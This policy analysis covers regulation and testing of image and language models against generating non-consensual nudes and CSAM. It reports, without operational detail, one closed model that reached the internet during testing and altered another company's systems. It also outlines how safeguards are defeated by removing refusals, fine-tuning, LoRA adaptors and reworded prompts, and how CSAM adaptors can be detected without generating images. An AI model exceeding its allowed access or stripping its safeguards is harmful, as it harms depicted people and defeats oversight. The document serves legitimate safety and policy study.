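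Black Forest Labs published no such limit. Its comparison also differs because it is about the strength of safeguards. A person set on making fake nudes would choose a rival model with weaker safeguards, so FLUX.2's release may do little to help or harm Marlowe. Being ten times better than those rivals is an achievement, but it is easier when the rivals are worse. A release condition that required only better results than the competition would let the least careful developers set the standard. Pellam could even argue that it has no reason to remove Marlowe from its own model, since strangers can already make pictures of her with others.

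### The American review that leaves out open weights

In August 2026 the US government finalised a voluntary scheme for reviewing AI models before their release. The White House does not plan to publish the text. According to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, people familiar with the scheme say that it examines models' cyber capabilities and covers only "state-of-the-art" closed models that pose a risk to national security. If so, it would not have applied to FLUX, whose risks are not cyber risks, or to gpt-oss, even though OpenAI tested that model's cyber capabilities.

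The White House has not explained the exclusion. Tech Brew suggests two likely reasons. One is that a safety review is of little use if anyone can remove the safeguards after downloading the model. The other is that the administration wants American companies to publish more open models to compete with cheap and increasingly capable Chinese ones. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has spoken of making American open-source AI the world's preferred choice.

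Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the exclusion makes no sense. He thinks a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but he sees no reason why publishing the weights should excuse a developer from reducing foreseeable risks. His best example is Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during cybersecurity testing through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, which would exempt that version from the government's review even though Meta could not recall it if something similar happened.

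Opponents reply that a review would be pointless because criminals won't use the model that the government approves. They can point to a test by Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. People don't need to remove the safeguards themselves. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that the Californian start-up Abliteration offers a version of the Chinese open model GLM-5.3 with most of its refusals removed.

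MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training a new model on their outputs, and that developers shouldn't leave safeguards out just because they can be removed. But MacCarthy underrates the difference between open and closed models, because a company that hosts a model can watch for such attempts and stop them, which the publisher of open weights can't do.

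A better answer to the objection comes from the gpt-oss study, in which OpenAI assumed that attackers would remove every refusal, removed them itself, and measured what the model could then do. A government reviewer could likewise test how dangerous a modified copy could be. The objection applies only to reviews that stop at checking whether the released model refuses requests. Testing modified copies would arguably be more useful for open models than for closed ones, because no one can act on the result once an open model is released.

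MacCarthy accepts that a mandatory scheme would need a ban on models that fail. His critics' second objection, which he quotes from the journalist Tony Peng, is that weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would bind only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy compares this to the claim that gun laws disarm only the innocent. He points out that governments ban plenty of things that determined people can still obtain, and that most users get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He expects prohibited models to survive in the criminal underground, where ordinary businesses would avoid them.

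How well this works depends on the size of the model. Someone who needs a data centre to run a model must usually rent one, and the provider can refuse. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single high-end processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one fits on a machine with 16 gigabytes. The latest small FLUX model can run on a graphics card with 8 gigabytes, which many gaming computers have. A ban could keep such models off the main download sites, but it could not remove the copies already on people's computers.

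MacCarthy proposes requiring foreign models to comply with American safety rules before they can enter the American market, and seeking an agreement with China on a narrow set of shared dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. He argues that exempting open models gives up leverage, because China's leading developers publish their weights and so have nothing to gain from co-operating. His critics would answer that those developers can reach foreign users without the American market, and that American companies would bear the cost of complying in the meantime.

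## The EU ban on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent

Black Forest Labs and OpenAI each chose the tests its own models had to pass before release. Since 2 December 2026, a company that offers an image generator in the European Union has also had to satisfy a legal test. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to ban systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent, and systems that generate CSAM. The ban covers apps made to digitally undress people. It also covers general image generators such as Pellam's, unless their safeguards are good enough.

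### From Grok to a ban

In early 2026, users of the social network X found that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs. They generated thousands of nude images, some of minors, and set off an international outcry, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). X then blocked Grok from undressing real people.

Köver (2026) recounts in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that nudification apps had been spreading for years and had caused their own scandals. These apps mostly came from small, dubious companies. Grok was a general-purpose product from a large company, so a ban on apps that advertise undressing would not have covered it.

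EU legislators were already revising the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mostly simplified the Act and postponed parts of it. The main duties for high-risk systems, for example, moved from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028. Members of the European Parliament pressed for a ban on nudification, which became one of the few additions that made the Act stricter. Michael McNamara and Arba Kokalari led Parliament's work on the revision (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Parliament approved the text in June, it became law in July, and companies had until 2 December to adapt their systems.

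McNamara described the ban as stopping the abuse "at source". Previously, victims had to seek a remedy after discovering an image. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this approach worked poorly. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 MEPs and found that the sites depicted 50 of them, including 46 women, in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. Most of the 50 were only associated with it. Eight, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online, while 22 had a biography or portrait next to a link to a nudification tool. The researchers argue that existing EU rules depend on victims finding and reporting the images, and put the strictest duties on large platforms although most of the harm occurs on small sites.

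### Which images count

The amendment adds two points to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. Point (ba) forbids realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" consent to the material's generation. Point (bb) forbids CSAM regardless of consent and even if the child depicted does not exist. It exempts activities that national law permits, such as some police work and authorised testing.

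Most of the detail is in Recital 12 of the European Union regulation. Recitals are numbered paragraphs that explain a law's aims, and courts use them to interpret its articles but not to override them. Recital 12 defines intimate parts as including the genitals, pubic area and anus, and exposed buttocks or female breasts. The person's face, voice or body must look or sound credible, but the setting need not. A lifelike nude of a real woman riding a dragon would therefore count. The definition excludes cartoons, as well as fake but realistic pictures of her in a bikini that don't reveal those parts. Editing an existing nude counts only if it exposes more or changes the sexual activity shown, so adjusting the brightness is allowed.

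Marlowe asked Pellam to stop its model from depicting her at all, and the ban doesn't give her that right. But it does protect her, and people who have never heard of Pellam, without anyone having to complain.

Consent makes the definition hard to apply because a model cannot check it. *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), a post on a Swedish digital-rights blog, raises this objection. Alexandersson expects companies to block too much, because excessive blocking costs them less than a large fine. That seems likely for general image models. The simplest way for Pellam to comply is to refuse every realistic nude of an identifiable person, including pictures that consenting adults want of themselves.

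### The test for providers

A provider, the AI Act's term for a company or person that puts a system on the market, can break the ban in two ways. One is to offer a system whose intended purpose is to generate the forbidden material. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use the provider specifies, including in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that invites visitors to make nude images of their classmates therefore has little basis for denying that this is the system's purpose.

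A company could instead describe its site as a tool for adults who want nude pictures of themselves. Under Recital 12, a system intended for such material should have a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating the depicted person's consent. A tick box doesn't do that, because it records only what the user claims.

The second way applies to systems with some other purpose, including general image models. The provider breaks the ban if the forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, a user can get it "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it and correct misuse.

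The article requires the outcome to be foreseeable and reproducible, given the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions. Since the Grok scandal, few providers of a photo editor that can draw naked bodies could claim not to have foreseen what people would try. "Reproducible" is harder to apply because the regulation gives no failure rate, though it presumably excludes a one-off result. Suppose a model undresses a person in a photo in 3 of every 1,000 attempts. A user who makes 1,000 independent attempts then has about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one such picture, and a regulator could reasonably call that reproducible.

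The phrase "significant technical modification" could refer to how much of the system changes or to how much skill the change takes. Deleting the few lines of code that run a filter is trivial in both senses, so a provider could hardly rely on it to escape the ban. Loading someone else's LoRA adaptor takes a few clicks but can change the model's behaviour completely. Fine-tuning the model oneself takes more work, though the attacks by Che and colleagues needed very little. The EU regulation doesn't define the phrase, so what the ban requires of open-weight models will depend largely on how courts interpret it.

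Under Recital 12, "reasonable" safeguards are those reasonable for the specific system. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material. A company that installs the best available filter but never tests it would fail the second condition, and thorough testing might not make up for an outdated filter.

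The state of the art is a stricter standard than the rival models in Black Forest Labs' published comparisons. It also changes over time, so a method that was adequate in 2026 may not be in 2028. Pellam can't update copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome, whereas the recital accepts a sufficient reduction in its likelihood. A strict court could rely on the article, but Recital 14 favours a more lenient reading. It justifies the ban as a proportionate limit on free expression and business, and stresses that general systems need only "reasonable and adequate" measures.

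**Correcting misuse.** A provider must also respond to misuse that it observes or others report, including circumvention of its safeguards. If it keeps control of the system, it can monitor for abuse, within the limits of privacy law, and fix weaknesses in its safeguards. Under Recital 12, corrections need only be reasonable, taking into account how the provider distributes the system, "such as open-source releases". The publisher of an open model could perhaps satisfy this by posting a corrected version and asking download sites to remove the old one. This is a much weaker remedy, but the publisher could not comply with a stricter requirement.

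The regulation doesn't require anyone to approve the safeguards before release. It also makes the lack of safeguards part of what is forbidden, so an authority would probably have to show that they were lacking before imposing a fine. The word "demonstrably" still gives Pellam a strong reason to have its evidence ready. Its thousand prompts containing Marlowe's name would be of almost no use as evidence, since they didn't test for nudity or for uploaded photographs.

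### Users and fines

The ban applies to users only if they set out to generate forbidden material. Someone who uses a poorly protected model for landscapes, or who gets a nude by accident, does not violate it. Alexandersson reads the ban as covering private individuals who make such pictures on a home computer. That is doubtful, because the rule on use refers to a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude personal, non-professional activity. He also notes that national criminal law usually deals with such people anyway.

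The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The percentage gives the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €700 million. For small and medium-sized businesses, however, the AI Act applies the lower of the two figures, so a nudification company with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €140,000. The fines therefore threaten large companies with general products much more than the obscure firms that make most nudification apps.

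### What the ban requires by way of removal

The regulation doesn't require providers to remove a capability from a model's weights. Recital 12 states that the ban shouldn't prevent providers from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate images, video and audio. That sentence refers to generation in general, not to nudes, but the recital also leaves several kinds of nudity outside the ban, including pictures of people who don't exist and medical images made with consent. The ban therefore permits models that can generate naked bodies. Pellam may even train and keep a model that would undress anyone, so long as it doesn't put that model on the market without safeguards or use it for that purpose.

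The recital then lists measures that could count as safeguards: data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design and output controls, prompt guardrails during use, content classifiers and filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and procedures for acting on reports. Data cleaning, which corresponds to data filtering, is the only one that keeps the model from learning something in the first place. Refusal training changes the weights but usually doesn't remove the capability. The remaining measures mostly work through the software or service around the model. In Bogen and colleagues' terms, most of the listed measures are suppression.

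The recital's list doesn't include concept erasure or machine unlearning. The recital introduces the list with "could include", so either method could still qualify if it was up to date and the provider could show that it worked. But a provider whose filters already work has no legal reason to erase anything. Consistent with this reading, the American law firm Paul, Weiss advises providers in *Next stop on the digital omnibus* to prioritise filtering of training data, classifiers for inputs and outputs, and content moderation.

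Open-weight models differ because users can leave out the guardrails, filters and abuse detection without significant technical modification. Of the protections the recital lists, the main technical ones left are data cleaning and refusal training. If neither is reliable enough, the publisher has to change the weights in some other way or keep them private. The ban never mentions removing capabilities after training, but it may push publishers of open image models to do so.

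Even then, the provider wouldn't have to prove that the capability is gone. Recital 12 calls for safeguards that withstand foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". Pellam would need to test rewritten prompts, adversarial prompts and uploaded photographs, as Cinder did for FLUX.2. It would probably not need to fine-tune its model to be as harmful as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The ban's standard therefore applies to the model as shipped and to whatever small changes the courts decide to include.

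### Four products under the test

The ban is easy to apply to nudification apps, whose purpose is to undress people in photographs. A provider may not offer such an app in the EU unless there is a reliable way to show that those people consented, however good the app's other filters are.

For a hosted general image model, such as Grok or the hosted version of Pellam's model, compliance depends on the safeguards, which can consist entirely of suppression. Köver points out that OpenAI and Google already block requests to show a person naked, but that users can get around the blocks. Rewording a request involves no technical modification, so such workarounds count against the provider. One successful workaround wouldn't necessarily put the company in breach, because a sufficient reduction is acceptable under the recital, but ignoring reports of it might. Köver reads the ban as applying only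 to the part of a general system that generates the forbidden material. On that reading, a company whose chatbot failed the test could switch off image editing and keep the rest.

Suppose instead that Pellam erases nudity from its model and publishes the weights. If it used a quick edit such as UCE, it would struggle to show that the result matched the state of the art, because AU removed far more unsafe pictures in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. Even AU might not be enough, because it left nearly three in ten of the unsafe pictures on ordinary prompts. Those tests used old models and text prompts, so Pellam would need results for its own model, including with uploaded photographs. Relative scores like those Black Forest Labs published would help show that its methods were up to date, but not that it had sufficiently reduced the risk.

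The resurgence that Suriyakumar and colleagues found complicates the question of who is responsible. A shop might fine-tune Pellam's model on its own swimwear photographs, unknowingly restore the ability to draw nudes, and offer the result to customers as a virtual fitting room. The shop may then be the provider of a system that produces forbidden material, without intending to. Whether Pellam also remains responsible depends partly on whether routine fine-tuning is a significant modification. If it isn't, Pellam's erasure has to survive fine-tuning, and most of the tested methods failed to do so.

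The fourth product is a LoRA adaptor that restores what Pellam erased. Its name and sample pictures may make its purpose clear. Alexandersson considers anyone who makes an adaptor for undressing people the provider of a prohibited system, and thinks sharing it on sites available in the EU is illegal. Köver reports that a person who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes liable for the modified version as a new system. Both readings make sense if the person distributes a working tool. It is less certain that they apply to an adaptor distributed on its own, because the file does nothing until someone loads it into a model.

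### When weights are not a system

That uncertainty affects the whole market in open weights, because the ban applies to an "AI system". The original AI Act distinguishes systems from models. According to one of its recitals, a model is a component of a system and becomes one only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. The new regulation keeps the distinction, since its rules on correcting bias refer to "AI systems and models", whereas points (ba) and (bb) mention only systems. A developer that publishes a file of weights without an app or an interface could argue that it has not placed a system on the market. Alexandersson is otherwise sure that sharing an adaptor for undressing people is illegal, but concedes that the ban may not cover distributing weights in the same way.

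There are also good arguments that the ban can cover open-source releases. Recital 12 of the European Union regulation mentions such releases when it discusses corrections, which would make little sense if they were always outside the ban. The article lists a system's training and architecture among the possible causes of forbidden output, and those are mainly properties of the model. The AI Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices. Developers also seldom publish weights alone. Black Forest Labs' model card for FLUX.1 Kontext includes sample code that loads the model and generates a picture, so a court might well treat the package as a system.

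The ban probably covers open models released with working software, but leaves some doubt about whether it covers bare weights and adaptors. If it does not cover them, a company that turned the weights into a product would have to supply the safeguards. If someone ran the weights at home, no developer or supplier would have a duty to prevent them from generating these images.

For CSAM, criminal law may close part of this gap. In June 2026, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU provisionally agreed to revise the EU directive on child sexual abuse. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) reports that the revised rules address AI systems "specifically designed or adapted" to produce such material. That phrase fits a deliberately altered model better than the ban's wording does, although it still refers to systems rather than models. Parliament and the Council must still formally adopt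 the revision, and each member state must then write it into national law.

### Objections to the ban

During the negotiations, the civil-society organisation AlgorithmWatch warned against making developers of open-source models liable for every conceivable misuse by other people. According to Köver, it argued that such liability would stifle independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. Unlike a company that runs a model on its own servers, a university group that publishes one cannot add filters or monitor users.

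Köver answers that under the final rules, a person who deliberately strips the safeguards from a model becomes responsible for the result. That deals with the most unfair outcome, in which a research group is held responsible for a stranger's modification. But the group still has to show that the model it released had adequate safeguards, without knowing which changes count as significant, and it may not be able to afford a tester like Cinder.

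Shultz and colleagues worry that the law will do too little. They want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, which steer visitors to nudification tools without generating anything themselves. They also want duties for app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars. Some evidence supports their concern about open models. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that the watchdog AI Forensics tested leading image tools on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Seven of nine would undress a woman in response to a plain request, without technical modification. Only 3 per cent had any moderation. If those tools count as systems and are still available unchanged, their providers have no obvious defence.

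These two demands conflict less than they seem to. AlgorithmWatch objects to liability for what other people do to a model after release. The tools that AI Forensics tested produced undressed images of people without any modification, so the ban could apply to their providers without making researchers liable for someone else's adaptor. The hard cases are models that don't readily produce such images as released but do after a small change.

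More broadly, Alexandersson objects that the EU has moved from regulating which content people may spread to regulating what technology can create. He fears that governments will later use the same controls against other content, and that users will switch to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad. The first fear is about future laws. The current ban covers only realistic intimate images of identifiable people and CSAM, and recital 14 relies on that narrow scope to justify limiting free expression. The second fear is more immediate, because such models already exist and people can run them offline. But some users will always look for the least restricted tool, and that isn't a reason to let the most convenient tools generate intimate images of people without their consent.

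### The first days of enforcement

National authorities and the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, share responsibility for enforcing the ban. The AI Office handles systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group develops both, with some exceptions, and systems embedded in very large online platforms or search engines. A future case about Grok on X would therefore probably go to the AI Office, while a case against a small nudification site running another company's model would go to a national authority. When national authorities ask the AI Office to act on a system it is responsible for, the Office has up to four months to tell them whether it will.

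Not all the national authorities responsible for enforcing the ban were ready. In Germany, the responsible authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. Köver reports that it received more than 40 new posts for its work under the AI Act. In the week before the ban took effect, 81 MEPs raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, The Brussels Times reported.

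The Commission first targeted the services through which people find these apps. On 2 December, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it questioned Apple and Google about their app stores, Google about its search engine, and Meta about its services. It asked how they had assessed the risks and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, people and organisations can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court. If someone offered a system that made nude pictures of her, Marlowe could therefore go to court without waiting for a regulator to act.

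The same announcement introduced draft guidelines on how the bans apply. They supplement the Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices and are open for consultation until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore had to comply, and could be fined, at least five weeks before the guidelines could be final. A provider that wants to know whether routine fine-tuning is a significant modification, or what evidence of adequacy an authority will accept, has reason to respond to the consultation. Pellam, whose only evidence is its thousand prompts, would be unwise to wait for the final guidelines before running better tests.

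Nudification sites had changed little by the first morning of the ban. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports a survey by the publication Indicator that found nine of the ten most-visited sites still accessible in Germany and Italy. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. Their main response to the law seemed to be adding checkboxes and pop-up warnings that asked users to confirm they had consent. At least two sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. If the label is accurate, these illegal services were using a general-purpose model that anyone can download.

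Indicator also tested ten sites by uploading a picture. None rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress the person without asking for payment, and six displayed a nude result for free. The testers didn't want to use a real person's photograph without consent, so they used a realistic AI-generated picture of an invented person. The ban protects only identifiable people, so undressing an invented one doesn't by itself break it. The results strongly suggest that the sites would do the same to Marlowe, but they don't prove it. Mantzarlis proposes letting regulators see fully how the sites process uploaded images, or creating a legally protected way to test the sites with real photographs that people have donated for the purpose.

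## Testing for images that are illegal to make

Indicator's testers used a picture of an invented person, but that substitute doesn't work for CSAM because the EU ban and British criminal law both cover images of invented children. Testers usually check whether a model can produce something by asking for it many times and counting the results, but with CSAM, every success creates a new illegal image.

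Because of this, most companies have relied on "indirect and imperfect methods", according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). A developer can check separately whether its model draws children and whether it draws naked adults, but neither result shows how readily the model combines the two. Pellam could therefore have trouble complying with the EU ban, which requires safeguards that demonstrably reduce the likelihood of CSAM, because criminal law may forbid the most direct demonstration. Legislators can address this by protecting approved testers from prosecution, or researchers can look for a test that produces no images.

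### The British testing defence

The British government chose the first course in November 2025, when it proposed a "technology testing defence" as an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. The bill already let ministers authorise tests of tools for making CSAM. In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter he sent as a Home Office minister, Lord Hanson (2025) explained that the amendment extended this power to extreme pornography, NCII and advice on grooming children. The bill became law on 29 April 2026 (UK Government, *Crime and Policing Bill 2025*). Its testing provisions, sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), took effect on 29 June.

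Those sections let the Secretary of State make regulations that create the defence, and then authorise particular people or organisations to use it. A tester needs both the regulations and an authorisation before generating anything. Parliament must approve the regulations, but not the choice of testers, which the UK Government's *Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* calls "essentially a contractual or regulatory process". The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) as examples of who could qualify. Ministers could also authorise civil servants. AISI expects few organisations to be authorised.

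The Act allows testing for two purposes. The first is to investigate whether someone has made or adapted a tool, such as a LoRA adaptor that police have found on a suspect's computer, for creating prohibited material. The second is to find out whether a technology can be used to create such material, whatever its maker intended. Testing Pellam's general image model would fall under the second purpose.

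Section 112 lists the crimes that the defence can cover. For England and Wales they include making, distributing and possessing indecent photographs of children, possessing a manual on abusing them, possessing extreme pornography, and creating a fake intimate image of an adult. An authorised tester could therefore also check whether Pellam's model undresses Marlowe. The list omits the offences that the same Act creates for pornography that shows sex between relatives or someone pretending to be under 16. Those offences were not in force when the Act passed, and ministers can add to the list by regulations.

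The Act lets ministers set conditions, change or withdraw an authorisation, charge fees to recover their costs, and make a breach of the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. It doesn't specify where testers may keep the images, who may look at them or how soon they must delete them, so these safeguards depend on the conditions that ministers attach. The government promised to convene experts in AI and child safety to design safeguards against leaks and to protect the researchers' wellbeing.

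Ministers will also have to decide whether testers may fine-tune a model, since offenders train open models further on abuse images. The listed crimes include making or adapting a child sexual abuse image-generator, so the regulations could let a tester adapt a model in this way to measure how much training that takes. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss in a similar test for other risks. But testing for this one would mean training on abuse images and creating a dangerous model. Ministers might reasonably allow it for only one or two laboratories, or not at all.

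### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

The government announced the defence on the day that the IWF published figures comparing January to October 2025 with the same months of 2024 (IWF, 2025). The headline figure was the number of reports of AI-generated CSAM that the IWF acted on, which more than doubled from 199 to 426. Each report concerns a webpage, which may contain one image or many. The notes to the government's announcement show that the number of individual images and videos fell by about 14 per cent over the same period, from 6,459 to 5,560.

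However, the material was more severe. Category A, the most serious legal category, rose from 2,621 items to 3,086, or from 41 to 56 per cent of the total. Images of children under three rose from 5 to 92. Video grew fastest. The UK Government's May factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the IWF identified 3,443 AI-generated videos in all of 2025, an increase of 26,385 per cent. That implies only 13 videos the year before, so the percentage mainly reflects a low starting point.

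None of these counts shows whether the offender used an ordinary model or one adapted for abuse. The factsheet gives some evidence of adaptation, since the IWF found an anonymous webpage linking to specialised models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Testing general models before release would not have covered these specialised models.

### Whether testing should be compulsory

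The National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC), a British charity, welcomed the defence, but Rani Govender, its policy manager for child safety online, argued that testing "cannot be optional" if it is to make a real difference, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* (2025). She wants companies to make safeguards against abuse an essential part of product design. A voluntary scheme will mostly attract developers who already care about the problem, and the ones most likely to publish an unsafe model can ignore it.

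Making the government's case in the House of Lords, Hanson said that companies and safety organisations risked prosecution if they created illegal images during a test (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The defence, he argued, would let a company find its model's weaknesses and design out the harmful outputs. This explains why testing should be lawful, but it doesn't explain why testing should be optional, which neither the announcement nor the memorandum addresses.

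The design of the scheme suggests one practical reason not to require every developer to run its own tests. Ministers want a few trusted organisations to handle this material under strict conditions, and such a duty would mean that many more companies handled illegal images. The law could instead require developers to submit their models to an authorised tester, but there would have to be enough testers to examine every model without long delays.

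A duty to test would also achieve little by itself. Sections 111 and 112 set no limit on how often a model may fail and no consequence for failing. Pellam could pay for a thorough test, learn that its model produces CSAM in one attempt out of fifty, and release the model without breaching either section. Voluntary testing will miss the worst developers, as the NSPCC says, but compulsory testing could do little about them unless Parliament also added a pass mark and a power to block release.

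### The position in the EU and the United States

EU law has no equivalent central authorisation scheme. Recital 13 of the European Union regulation says the CSAM ban should not prevent the use of a system where national law provides a "without right" defence. The phrase comes from the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which requires member states to punish certain acts when a person commits them without right. The recital lists red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, as a legitimate use when the purpose is to assess whether the system complies with the ban.

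Recital 13 helps testers only where national law already protects them, so the same test could be lawful in one member state and a crime in another. Its stated purpose is also fairly narrow. A developer checking its own product fits that purpose well, but a university group comparing erasure methods on an old model may not. The recital concerns only CSAM, but for NCII, testers can ask consenting adults for photographs.

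American law is stricter. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) state in *Evaluation without Generation* that even attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States, regardless of intent or success. On that account, a tester could break the law by typing a request, even if the model refuses it. Anyone repeating the external CSAM tests of FLUX.1 Kontext would need to do so in a country where such testing is legal.

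In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports from technology companies and the public, received 4,700 reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. It received more than 1.5 million in 2025, according to *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, an MIT press release on WebWire.

### Gaussian probing

*Evaluation without Generation*, a paper mainly by researchers at MIT and the child-safety organisation Thorn, tests LoRA adaptors, which offenders can easily share. The researchers could not ask a model for illegal pictures, so they looked for signs of specialisation inside it.

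Their method, Gaussian probing, starts by loading an adaptor into the base model it was made for. A program then feeds the model random noise without any prompt. As the model begins to remove the noise, the program records the numerical signals at chosen layers of the network. It averages these signals over many steps and many samples of noise:

Φ(Δ) = (1/*m*) Σⱼ (1/*T*) Σₜ *H*ₜ(Δ, νⱼ).

Δ stands for the adaptor's changes to the weights, νⱼ is one of *m* samples of noise, and *H*ₜ is the set of signals recorded at step *t* of *T*. The result, Φ, is a list of numbers that acts as a fingerprint of the adaptor. The researchers compute fingerprints for adaptors whose content they already know, and use them to train a simple classifier to tell harmful adaptors from harmless ones. The program never turns the signals into a picture.

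An auditor could also apply a classifier directly to the adaptor's weights, but many differences between weights have little effect on what a model draws. For a small adaptor, the change in the signals is approximately

*H*(Δ, ν) − *H*(0, ν) ≈ *J* · Δ,

where *J* measures how sensitive the signals are to each weight. A change to a weight that hardly matters is multiplied by a number close to zero and nearly disappears. A change that alters the model's behaviour remains visible.

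The researchers first compared the two approaches on lawful material. They trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the training settings at random. Both approaches separated the two groups well. On two of the three base models, the classifier that read the weights did better than Gaussian probing on new collections of pictures. But it could also tell one harmless collection from another, so its results partly reflected where the pictures came from. On those two models, Gaussian probing could barely distinguish collections of the same kind, which suggests that it was responding to the content.

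The researchers then tested their methods on about a thousand adaptors from the model-sharing site CivitAI. Creators of pornographic adaptors tended to use settings that produce larger changes to the weights, so a classifier could do well just by measuring the size of the changes. An uploader could defeat such a classifier by rescaling the file. To simulate this, the researchers set every layer's changes to the same overall size. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random pornographic adaptor above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After the rescaling, the score for reading the weights fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while the score for Gaussian probing rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943.

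### What the 100 per cent result supports

For the main test, the researchers gained access to adaptors specialised for CSAM through organisations with legal authority to hold them, and the adaptors stayed with those organisations. The team combined them with about a thousand ordinary and pornographic adaptors from CivitAI, then repeatedly trained the classifier on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest. The classifier identified every CSAM adaptor for all three base models.

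The fourth column below, calculated from the sample sizes, gives the highest rate of missed adaptors that is consistent with finding no misses, at 95 per cent confidence.

| Base model | CSAM adaptors tested | Missed | Miss rate could be as high as | Ordinary adaptors wrongly flagged as CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% | Under 1% |
| SDXL 1.0 | 34 | 0 | 8% | Under 1% |
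| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4% | 4.2% |

Even these limits hold only if the adaptors were a random sample of what offenders make. If several came from the same person or used the same pictures, the classifier had an easier task than a hosting platform would. Outsiders can't check this because the researchers withheld all details of the adaptors' origin and verification, with good reason, since those details could help people find the files. The researchers describe their results as evidence that the classes are separable in their data, and do not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

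The comparison still favours Gaussian probing. On the CSAM adaptors, classifiers that read the weights scored between 0.68 and 0.87 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. These classifiers had too few examples to learn from, given how many numbers each adaptor contains.

MIT's press release describes the method as "100 percent accurate" at identifying adaptors specialised for CSAM, but that figure covers only the harmful adaptors it caught, not the harmless ones it flagged. These false alarms matter on a large site such as CivitAI, which has reported that users trained hundreds of thousands of new adaptors in a single month. Suppose a platform screens 100,000 adaptors for FLUX, of which 100 are specialised for CSAM. At the rates in the table, the classifier would catch all 100 but also flag about 4,200 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 43 would be correct. Moderators could not check the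 flagged adaptors by generating pictures, so they would need to rely on the uploader's description and history, run a second kind of test, or pass the file to someone with legal authority to examine it.

The FLUX result may improve with more noise samples. For security and cost reasons, the researchers used only four per adaptor on that model, compared with 512 on the other two. The classifier also flagged between 2 and 4 per cent of the pornographic adaptors as CSAM. The researchers suspect that some of these adaptors' creators had trained them on abuse images, in which case those flags were correct.

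### Why the method cannot clear a base model

Gaussian probing tests only whether someone trained a given adaptor directly on abuse images. A release condition for Pellam's model would need a test of whether the model can produce such images at all. A model that does so by combining lawful concepts, without any training on CSAM, might have no trace of the specialisation that the classifier detects.

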